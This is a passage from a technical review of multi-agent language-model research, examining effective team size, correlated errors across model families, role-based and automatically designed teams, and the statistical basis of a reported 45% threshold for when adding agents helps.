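| GSM-Hard, debate | 1.79 | 1.1 | 26.4% |
| GSM-Hard, self-correction | 6.10 | 1.4 | 28.2% |
| MMLU-Hard, debate | 1.12 | 1.1 | 57.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, self-correction | 1.21 | 1.1 | 58.7% |
| GPQA, debate | 1.15 | 1.1 | 31.8% |
| GPQA, self-correction | 1.29 | 1.2 | 31.3% |

On GSM-Hard, the number of effective answers levelled off at about 1.8 with debate (β = 0.01) but kept growing slowly with self-correction and noise (β ≈ 0.25), reaching more than six. But the additional answers were mostly different wrong numbers. Self-correction was less than two points more accurate than debate, which could be chance, and its effective team size was still only 1.4.

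Both methods scored much higher on GSM-Hard than the 10.0% for a single answer, but most of that gain came from revising. Accuracy from voting on the first answers stayed about the same from two agents to thirty. The prompt may have enlarged the gain because it told agents to write the answer before their reasoning, so they could work through the problem only by revising. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, thirty agents scored at most about three points higher than one.

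Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to teams of two, three and five agents and used it to predict the number of effective answers in teams of seven to thirty. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen and 12% for Llama, so a small pilot can show whether a larger team of the same kind will produce more varied answers. For mixed teams, the average error was 27%.

### Independent samples with correlated results

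Samples from one model on a given question are independent, because each is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Across a whole benchmark, their correctness is still correlated, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A sample on a random question has a 50% chance of being right. But if one sample is right, the question is probably easy, and a second sample is right 82% of the time.

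This correlation equals the variance of the success rate across questions divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. In the example it is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so thirty samples are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, even though no agent has read another's answer. Effective team size therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the agents.

Bertalanič and Fortuna treat the correlation between samples, ρ, inconsistently. They write that independent sampling has ρ = 0 by construction, which is true for a single question. But Qwen's first answers on MMLU-Hard, before any communication, had a correlation of 0.957. On nearly every question the samples were either all right or all wrong, so thirty samples were equivalent to 1.04 independent ones.

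An appendix estimates social influence separately from difficulty by subtracting the correlation that each question's first-round accuracy would predict. On MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation was 0.74 for debate, 0.33 for self-correction and 0.04 for noise, which suggests that debaters influence one another beyond what difficulty explains. The correction is rough, though, because if all the agents improve on a question between rounds, the shared improvement also counts as dependence. On GPQA, two of the three values were negative, and on GSM-Hard the estimate exceeded 1, so the paper omits it.

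The count of effective answers has a similar problem. Thirty independent agents that each choose A 90% of the time and B otherwise would produce only about 1.4 effective answers. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, no team can produce more than four, so a ceiling on this measure doesn't show that the agents conformed.

### Mixing model families

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, mixing model families raised the ceiling but did not remove it. Compared with a team of Qwen agents, an equal mix of Qwen, Llama and Ministral raised the fitted ceiling from 1.7 to 2.9 effective answers on GSM-Hard and from about 1.2 to between 1.8 and 1.9 on the other two benchmarks. β stayed at 0 on all three, meaning a ceiling remained, so their conclusion that only mixing model families escapes it goes further than their results support.

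Comparing with Qwen also makes mixing look better. At thirty agents, debating teams of only Ministral agents produced a higher number of effective answers than the mixed teams on all three benchmarks (2.45 against 2.25 on GSM-Hard). More varied answers were not reliably more accurate. The mixed team scored 32.0% on GSM-Hard, against Qwen's 26.4%, but 44.5% on MMLU-Hard, against Qwen's 57.9%. The mixed teams answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so these comparisons are approximate.

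On MMLU-Hard, agents from different families agreed almost as much as agents from the same family, with agreement scores of 0.83 and 0.88. If every agent came from a different family and each pair had a score of 0.83, the formula would still limit the team to 1/0.83, or about 1.2, effective agents.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for mixing. It compares teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Sixteen identical voters scored 65.3% on average. Two agents that differed in both model and persona (an instruction such as "You are a careful logician") scored 67.7%, and the best team of this kind reached 76.9%. Personas alone added almost nothing to the best voting score, while mixing models alone raised it from 65.5% to 71.5%.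 The scores for identical agents are averages over the three models, so the comparison doesn't show that a mixed team beats identical agents running the best of the three.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to diversity among correct lines of reasoning. They turned each agent's text into a vector and estimated how many distinct directions the vectors covered, much as the Vendi score does. They did this separately for correct and incorrect agents. High-accuracy configurations tended to have more diversity among the correct agents than among the incorrect ones. A correct answer is probably more robust when several different arguments support it, whereas varied wrong answers split the incorrect agents' votes.

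But diversity among correct agents doesn't fully explain the paper's results. On ARC, a set of school science questions, this diversity was 1.18 with identical agents, 1.22 with mixed models and 1.32 with personas, yet accuracy was higher with mixed models (83.8%) than with personas (81.5%). Higher accuracy can also raise this diversity, since a larger set of correct texts usually contains more variety.

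### How often models from different companies share errors

Combining different companies' models helps most if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

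Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. This would make mixing less useful as models improve. Some of the agreement must come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key affects every model. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A checker from a different company can therefore miss errors that it shares with the model it checks.

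A mixed team can have far fewer independent votes than members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the relation between pairs of sentences. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

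The panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% on three datasets, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. But picking the best judge requires some questions with known answers. On the main dataset, differences in question difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes, or 13.5% when the questions were divided more finely. Kohli estimated difficulty from how much people disagreed, and questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models. The judges also shared a bias towards the label "contradiction", which accounted for half of the cases in which all nine were wrong.

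A panel can be useful even when its effective size is small. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations with different models and prompts counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family was more useful than adding a new prompt.

### Accuracy that falls in larger teams

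A team's effective size may stop growing without its accuracy falling. In the experiment with teams of up to thirty, individual agents' accuracy after debate varied by at most about 1.3 points across team sizes. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy did fall with a different design. One to eight copies of a model spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer.

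With Llama and Qwen models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, accuracy often rose and then fell as the team grew. With versions of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it only fell. Token use grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. If four agents write three times each, they produce 12 messages and read 78 in total, counting repeats and the reading for the final answer. Eight agents produce 24 and read 300.

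A longer conversation might confuse a model, so Li and colleagues padded the text to the same length for every team size. Scores still rose and then fell as teams grew. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, each repeated three times, so the drop from four agents to eight was only four answers out of 51. Philosophy scores with Llama instead fell and then partly recovered.

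The claim of a general inverted U is also partly circular, because Li and colleagues apply it only to teams that match or beat a single agent at two or more sizes, which leaves out cases where accuracy simply falls. They have better support for their finding that a single agent reasoning step by step matched or beat the best team on abstract algebra and competition mathematics. Agents in the teams had to continue one another's unfinished reasoning, and no vote or checker corrected mistakes along the way.

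### Whether more agents produce more ideas

In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent produced ideas that varied more in meaning than those of teams given the same prompts. They attribute this to the single agent's ability to read its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them, while parallel agents often think of the same things. Asking one agent for several answers in a single response produced the most varied ideas, with no loss of logical validity.

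Letting agents talk to one another doesn't seem to reliably make their output more varied in meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), increasing a team from one agent to ten made its wording more varied, but didn't consistently do the same for its meaning. The ten-agent condition had only six runs.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

Most of these experiments used small open models on short questions, and the few tests of stronger models found even less variety. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, thirty debaters produced 1.24 effective answers, compared with 1.79 for the 7B model. Five copies of Qwen3-8B debating in thinking mode produced 1.02 on MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna take this to mean that stronger reasoning makes agents conform more, but Qwen3-8B was right 87.2% of the time on its own, so its copies would usually agree even without influencing each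 other.

The teams also didn't use tools, have separate roles or work on multi-step projects, any of which could give agents different information and so lower the correlation. Bertalanič and Fortuna didn't run a team of the strongest model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 97.0% on MMLU-Hard by itself, so a team could have gained at most three points there.

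## Teams with assigned roles and automatically designed teams

Each agent in a role-based team does a different job and passes its work to the next, whereas in most of the teams described so far, every agent worked on the whole question. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) modelled a role-based team on a software company.

When a user asks MetaGPT for a program, such as a small game, an agent acting as product manager writes a requirements document. An architect agent turns this document into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, with a diagram of how the parts interact. The project manager divides the design into tasks. The engineer writes the code, then writes and runs unit tests and debugs for up to three rounds, and a quality-assurance engineer writes further tests.

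The agents exchange documents instead of chatting. Each one posts its document to a shared pool, reads only the documents that concern its role, and starts once everything it needs is there. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message gets distorted as it passes from person to person. (Losses at hand-offs come up again with long tasks.)

With GPT-4, MetaGPT passed the tests on 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions, and on 87.7% of the similar MBPP. Both were the best results at the time. Running and fixing the code accounted for 4.2 and 5.4 of those points, respectively. On seven larger projects, human raters scored MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 for how well they ran. ChatDev, another simulated software company from 2023, whose agents work through dialogue, scored 2.25. MetaGPT used 31,255 tokens and ChatDev used 19,292.

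Hong and colleagues also removed roles one at a time. An engineer alone produced programs rated 1.0 that needed ten manual corrections, at a cost of $0.92. Adding the product manager, architect and project manager raised the rating to 4.0 and cut the corrections to 2.5, at a cost of $1.39. That is a large gain for about 50% more money, but it comes from only two tasks. The main experiments also don't compare the team with a single agent that uses as many tokens and writes the same requirements and design before coding.

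Later results suggest that team structure matters little on short questions. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 software frameworks for building agents, including single-agent, role-based and hierarchical designs. Twelve of them averaged between 74.6% and 75.9% on three reasoning benchmarks. Most of the others did worse because of faulty coordination software. One ran for 11 days without finishing a benchmark because its context kept growing, and another spent $1,434 in a day on retries.

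### Networks of up to a thousand agents

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) tested much larger teams of GPT-3.5 agents using a system called MacNet, which arranges agents in a network with no loops. An actor at each node holds a draft, and a critic on each link tells the next actor how to improve it. Only the revised draft moves on, so the text an agent must read grows in proportion to the number of nodes rather than to its square. By contrast, each agent in the teams Li and colleagues tested read the whole conversation, and accuracy often fell as the team grew.

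The number of actors doubled from 1 up to 64. A fully connected network of 64 actors has 2,016 links, each with its own critic, so the largest networks had well over a thousand agents. Quality, averaged over four tasks, rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, at around a hundred agents for most network shapes. The paper describes this with the curve

quality = δ + γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α)))

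where n is the number of actors and the other four values depend on the network's shape. However large n becomes, quality can't exceed δ + γ. Seven team sizes are few for fitting four values, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

The paper also tested simpler methods with as many model calls as MacNet. Majority voting gained only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents. This comparison appears to favour the network, but the single-agent baseline was weak, scoring 35.4% on MMLU. One answer from a GPT-3.5 model scored 63.9% in the debate experiments of Du and colleagues, though with different prompts and questions. A chain of four actors scored 66.3%, so a better baseline might have removed most of the gain on MMLU. On HumanEval, the same chain scored 37.2% and a single agent 61.0%.

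Some of the gain may also come from output length. Going from one actor to 16 made the outputs 7.5 times as long, and the paper acknowledges that some of its measures give higher scores to longer outputs.

### Fourteen types of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected traces (records of everything the agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. They read 150 traces closely to develop a list of 14 failure types, then used a model to label a larger set. The table gives each type's share of the failures found in 1,642 traces.

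| Category | Failure type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Violating the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Violating the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
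| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Many of these failures can also happen with a single agent, which can repeat steps, drift off the task or act against its own reasoning. The clearest communication failures are failing to ask for clarification, ignoring input and withholding information, and together they make up less than 10% of the failures. All the traces came from teams, so the shares can't show whether a single agent would have failed less often.

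The shares are also approximate, since *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges given the same inputs and definitions can disagree about why a team failed. Some failures are also more mundane than this list suggests. In *MASLab* (2025), wrongly formatted answers caused 57% of the AgentVerse framework's failures on MATH.

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev. Better role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 points, and a check of the program against the task's overall objective raised it by 15.6 points. Design changes can therefore improve a badly designed team without changing the model, but these results don't show that the improved team would beat a single agent with the same check.

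### Automatically designed teams against a vote

Some researchers have a program design the team instead of writing the roles by hand. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six frameworks that do this with a majority vote over five samples.

- **DyLAN** starts with four agents in different roles, ranks them and keeps the best for later rounds.
- **MAS-Zero** tries one answer, a vote, self-critique and a debate, then designs new teams over five rounds. A verifier picks one of the results.
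- **ADAS** and **AFlow** write team designs as code and search for those that score well on practice questions.
- **MaAS** learns which operations to run and samples a combination for each question.
- **MAS-Orchestra** trains a coordinating model to choose among agents that answer once, vote, critique themselves or debate.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B (an open-weight OpenAI model) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Maths), SWE-bench Lite, and BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require searching a fixed collection of over 100,000 documents. The table shows accuracy with GPT-5 and total cost in dollars for the baselines and three of the frameworks.

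| Method | GPQA Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 87.1% ($7) | 29.9% ($34) | 43.9% ($15) | 83.3% ($13) |
| Vote over five | 87.4% ($46) | 33.9% ($116) | 57.1% ($286) | 83.9% ($67) |
| DyLAN | 82.3% ($38) | 35.5% ($115) | 56.0% ($227) | 76.2% ($46) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8% ($637) | 38.2% ($1,288) | 45.5% ($998) | 71.6% ($1,370) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5% ($42) | 37.6% ($147) | 41.8% ($84) | 77.9% ($87) |

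The vote beat all three on every benchmark except HLE-Maths. ADAS, AFlow and MaAS also scored below it on the other three benchmarks. With GPT-4o, no framework beat the vote on HLE-Maths, SWE-bench Lite or BrowseComp-Plus. Using a better model helped far more than using a team. On GPQA, MAS-Zero with GPT-4o scored 43.4% and cost $260. That was about half the score of a single GPT-5 answer, and it cost 36 times as much.

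On HLE-Maths, MAS-Zero scored 4.3 points higher than the vote but cost 11 times as much, and nobody tested a vote with that budget. MAS-Orchestra is the more interesting exception, because it gained 3.7 points, or about six of the 168 questions, for only 27% more money. With Gemini, DyLAN scored 32.1% and the vote 26.2%, but that was a single run. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a team helps only if the underlying model is strong enough, which fits GPT-4o's scores of under 5% with every method.

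The paper's claim that voting consistently wins is a little too strong, even apart from HLE-Maths. On GPQA, DyLAN beat the vote with GPT-OSS-120B (75.7% against 71.5%) and with Gemini (87.3% against 83.1%), and it cost less both times. The baselines also had an advantage, because the paper reports each one's best score across the different frameworks' setups. On SWE-bench Lite, a vote over only five samples cost 19 times as much as one answer, which suggests that the setups weren't the same.

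The costs also include the search for a design, an expense that a user could spread over many more questions by reusing the design. Each benchmark provided only 32 practice questions for the search. If a design is right 85% of the time, its score on 32 questions has a standard error of about 6 points, so a search over 20 or 30 designs can easily pick one that scored well by luck. Jwalapuram and colleagues used the frameworks' default settings and acknowledge that more tuning might help.

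Jwalapuram and colleagues also found that half of AFlow's 14 final designs ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which is just a small vote. DyLAN's agents agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Replacing DyLAN's expert roles with four identical assistants raised accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. MAS-Zero's verifier chose an answer from the later rounds less than 15% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards whichever answer comes first, although choosing the first of several equally good answers does no harm.

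### A finance task with an expert-designed team

The four benchmarks might have little work to divide among agents, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that suits a team. Each of 588 problems contains a month of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. In one example, George, Kevin and Michael have each sold Nvidia shares, and the question is who could have bought them earliest and still made an overall profit of 1%. George could have paid up to $189.67 per share, Kevin $165.97 and Michael $181.82. The price was low enough for George on December 29 and for Michael on January 20, but never for Kevin, so the answer is George.

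They also designed a team for it by hand. One agent extracts the investors' names, the profit target and whether the question asks for the earliest or the latest date. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third calculates the required price using only that data. An ordinary Python script starts the agents, handles the investors in parallel and compares the results.

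| Model | Vote over five | Expert-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% ($478) | 96.5% ($555) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% ($15) | 36.1% ($5) |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% ($170) | 22.6% ($245) |

The best automatic design with GPT-5 gained 6 points over the vote at 1.9 times the cost, while the expert's team gained 39.5 points at a 16% higher cost. GPT-4o didn't benefit because it kept making mistakes in finding prices and calculating, and dividing a task doesn't help a model that can't do the parts reliably.

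The gain for GPT-5 is one of the largest at nearly equal cost, but it doesn't show that several agents are needed. The expert supplied the solution method, and the same researchers wrote the task, so the team's steps match how the researchers generated the answers. The script also does the final comparison instead of the model. Running the investors in parallel saves time but doesn't make any calculation more accurate.

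Giving each agent only the text it needs might help, though probably less than it seems. Jwalapuram and colleagues describe the price data as more than 50,000 tokens long, but they report an average problem length of about 4,300 tokens, which is short for GPT-5.

A rough calculation shows how much the division alone could contribute. One GPT-5 answer was right 48.5% of the time. Suppose a problem has four investors, errors are independent, and the answer is right only if all four calculations are. Each calculation is then right about 83% of the time. If a script with no specialised roles asked for each investor's result separately, five times, and took the majority for each, all four would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 57.0% from voting on whole answers. The assumptions are crude, because one wrong calculation doesn't always change the winner.

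There is no comparison with a single GPT-5 agent that follows the same steps in one context and uses Python for the arithmetic and the final comparison. If that agent also scored about 96%, the gain would come from the expert's method and the code rather than from the separate agents.

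## A controlled experiment on tool-using tasks

A model can answer most of the exam and puzzle questions in the experiments so far without looking anything up. An agent working with tools has to search, read what comes back and decide what to do next, and an early mistake can spoil the later steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with teams on this kind of work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They released the first version in December 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised one as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

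The experiment compares a single-agent system with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralized team, an orchestrator (an agent that hands out subtasks and combines the results) directs three others for up to five rounds. In a decentralized team, three agents discuss the task for three rounds and try to agree. In a hybrid team, there is an orchestrator, but the other agents can also message one another.

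All five systems get the same tools and the same task prompts. Kim and colleagues ran each with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A configuration is one model in one structure on one benchmark. The first version had four benchmarks and therefore 9 × 5 × 4 = 180 configurations:

- **Finance-Agent** asks questions that take a human expert 15 to 30 minutes.
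- **BrowseComp-Plus** requires searching many documents for an answer.
- **Workbench** covers office jobs such as email and scheduling, with 16 tools.
- **PlanCraft** asks the agent to craft items in the game Minecraft.

The later version added SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then, so the additions used eight models and brought the total to 260. Each new benchmark has 20 tasks, compared with 50 to 100 in the earlier ones.

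### Large gains on finance, large losses on crafting

The table shows success rates averaged over the models. The figures marked "about" come from percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Highest reported team score | Lowest reported team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
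| Workbench | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |

Kim and colleagues report changes as percentages of the single agent's score, which makes them look bigger than they do in points. The centralized team's 80.8% gain on finance (80.9% in the first version) is 28 points, and the decentralized team's 9.2% gain on web browsing is only 2.9 points. With 900 attempts per structure, the standard error of the web browsing difference is about 2 points if the attempts are independent, so that gain could be due to chance. On PlanCraft, every team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%.

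The traces suggest why the two extremes differ. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six diorite blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The finance questions have independent parts, so one agent could research the news, another the company's regulatory filings and a third its operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent ran its searches one at a time and covered less.

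This is a plausible account of when dividing work helps, but the finance result doesn't show that the improvement came from coordination. Independent teams, whose agents never exchanged messages, still scored about 20 points above the single agent, which is roughly 70% of the centralized team's gain. Most of the improvement may therefore come from doing three times as much research. Joining three reports end to end might also satisfy more of the benchmark's expert-written rubric than one report would. The averages also don't show whether the teams answered any questions that one agent would never get right.

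### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues write that they matched the single agent and the teams on total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. The single agent could take at most ten steps, while three agents could take a total of 27 in a decentralized team and 45 in a centralized one. On average, the single agent used 7.2 turns, decentralized and centralized teams used 26 to 28, and hybrid teams used 44.

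The paper also reports successes per 1,000 tokens. Dividing each structure's success rate by this figure gives its relative token use. Independent teams used about 1.3 times as many tokens as the single agent, centralized and decentralized teams about three times as many, and hybrid teams 4.8 times as many. Perhaps the 4,800 tokens leave out the messages that agents write and read.

Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule about which side used more tokens, the difference in budgets matters much more for the teams' gains than for their losses. On PlanCraft, the single agent won with the smaller budget, so matching the budgets would not reverse the teams' loss. On finance, the teams won with the larger budget, and a single agent with 30 or 45 steps might have closed much of the gap. The paper does not include that comparison.

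Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns T used by n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They infer that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. Their own test of team size doesn't fit that limit well. In teams of one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size.

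Combining strong and weak models didn't overcome these limits. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher.

### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the first version, reported that independent teams amplified errors by 17.2 times and centralized teams by 4.4 times. They described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent teams failed 17.2 times as often as the single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed on every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

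The revised paper distinguishes two measures. The task-level one is the ratio of failure rates:

(1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

where P is the share of tasks completed. The overall success rates are 46.6% for the single agent, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for centralized teams. These give ratios of 1.18 and 1.01.

The values 17.2 and 4.4 belong to the other measure, which Kim and colleagues call trace-level. They define it as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the agents' traces. They give no formula, so it's hard to tell what 17.2 means. The definition also fits independent teams badly, because their agents don't coordinate and the paper's breakdown of errors lists no coordination failures for them.

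The three kinds of team whose agents communicate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. This supports the more modest claim that checking agents' work before the final answer catches some mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, which included their other measures, trace-level amplification didn't significantly predict success by itself (p = 0.66).

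*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper, nonetheless cites the larger number, 17.2, as consistent with its prediction that agents with no way of checking one another amplify errors most.

### The 45% threshold

The best-known result of the study is a threshold. When a single agent already completes more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse. Kim and colleagues derived it from a regression, a formula fitted to all the configurations that predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and various measures of coordination. Two of its terms determine the threshold. Let z be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The predicted effect of a larger team is then proportional to

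0.040 − 0.236z

This is positive when z is below 0.17 and negative above it. Kim and colleagues convert z = 0.17 to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and using those two values in the formula gives thresholds from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The single agent's average scores on the six benchmarks have a mean of about 46% and a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the threshold could lie between roughly 42% and 54%. Differences between models would widen that range.

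The evidence that a threshold exists is also weaker than it first appears. The second coefficient, −0.236, has a p-value of 0.004 if every configuration is treated as independent evidence. But configurations tested on the same benchmark are not independent, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105. They still call saturation their most robust finding, citing a p-value of 0.004 that survives the correction. That p-value is for a different term, the single agent's success rate by itself, whose coefficient is positive. The positive coefficient means that systems do better on tasks that a single agent does well, which would be true with or without a threshold.

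### Whether a ceiling could produce the threshold

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as the single agent improves, and a smooth decline can look like a sudden break. This ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because it makes gains smaller without turning them into losses. A single agent at 45% also has 55 percentage points left to gain.

However, a ceiling and a constant rate of damage would be enough to produce such a threshold, without any change in the model's ability at that point. If a team completes a share g of the tasks that a single agent fails, and fails a share h of the tasks that the single agent completes, then the team helps only when the single agent's success rate is below g/(g + h), as with correction and corruption in debate. With g = 0.20 and h = 0.24, that is about 45%.

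If this is right, each kind of task would have its own threshold, because g and h depend on how well the work divides. Splitting up a crafting recipe causes many attempts to fail, which probably happens rarely with financial research. A single 45% threshold would then mostly reflect the choice of benchmarks.

The six benchmarks can't settle this because the single agent's success rate and the type of task vary together, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also notes. Finance-Agent has a single-agent score below the threshold and divides easily, while PlanCraft has a score above it and doesn't divide, so either property could explain why their results differ. The other benchmarks fit the threshold less well. Workbench has the highest single-agent score, yet decentralized teams gained 3.5 points on it. Terminal-Bench has a score well below 45%, but centralized teams lost 6.6 points on it.

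### From scaling principle to selection rule

The claims became more cautious as the experiment grew. In January 2026, Kim and Liu presented "the first quantitative scaling principles for AI agent systems" and a regression that explained 51.3% of the variance in success rates. After the experiment expanded to six benchmarks, Kim and colleagues tested the regression on configurations left out of the fit, and it explained 37.3%. A formula with four parameters instead of 20, and no measures of coordination, explained 36.0%. The coordination measures the study was designed to collect therefore add little to the prediction. The estimated penalty for inefficient coordination on tasks with many tools also shrank, from a coefficient of −0.267 to −0.096.

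In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Their main evidence is that the rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 15 of 16 validation configurations (94%), each of which paired a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

With 20 tasks per pairing, chance could produce a good part of that agreement. Suppose a single agent and a team would each complete 45% of the tasks in the long run. If the single agent happens to complete 11 of the 20, it scores above the threshold, and the team's average of nine looks like a loss. If the single agent happens to complete seven, it scores below the threshold, and the team's nine looks like a gain. The rule appears to work both times, although the two systems are equally good. Using one set of runs to place each model above or below 45%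 and a fresh set to compare it with the team would remove this bias.

The regression also selects the best of the five structures for 87% of left-out configurations, but those come from the same benchmarks as the configurations it was fitted to. Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It ranked the hybrid team first for all three, but that team was never the best. The threshold did better. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, whereas one Gemini model rose from 36% to 50% and the other from 34% to 48%. These gains are somewhat inflated, because each compares one single-agent score with the best of four team scores.

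### A test on agents that serve customers

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the threshold on a different kind of work, customer service. An agent, or a team led by a planner, follows a written policy while helping a customer played by another model. In the telecom tasks, the customer also controls part of the system, so the agent has to ask the customer to take some actions.

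With the same simulated customer throughout, the single agent was the better choice at every level of model ability and cost a fraction as much. If the threshold had carried over, weak models should have gained from working in teams. The paper's explanation is that the customer reveals information turn by turn, so a planner can't divide the task in advance. This result fits the contrast between finance and crafting better than it fits a single threshold for all tasks.

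The test also has limits. Only two of its combinations of model and task were clearly below the 45% threshold, where teams are predicted to help. The planner never saw descriptions of the tools its agents used, which might have handicapped the team. The result also depended partly on the simulated customer. In one combination close to the threshold, replacing the model that played the customer turned a tie between the team and the single agent into a 10-point lead for the team.

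## Long tasks: one agent or a chain of fresh agents

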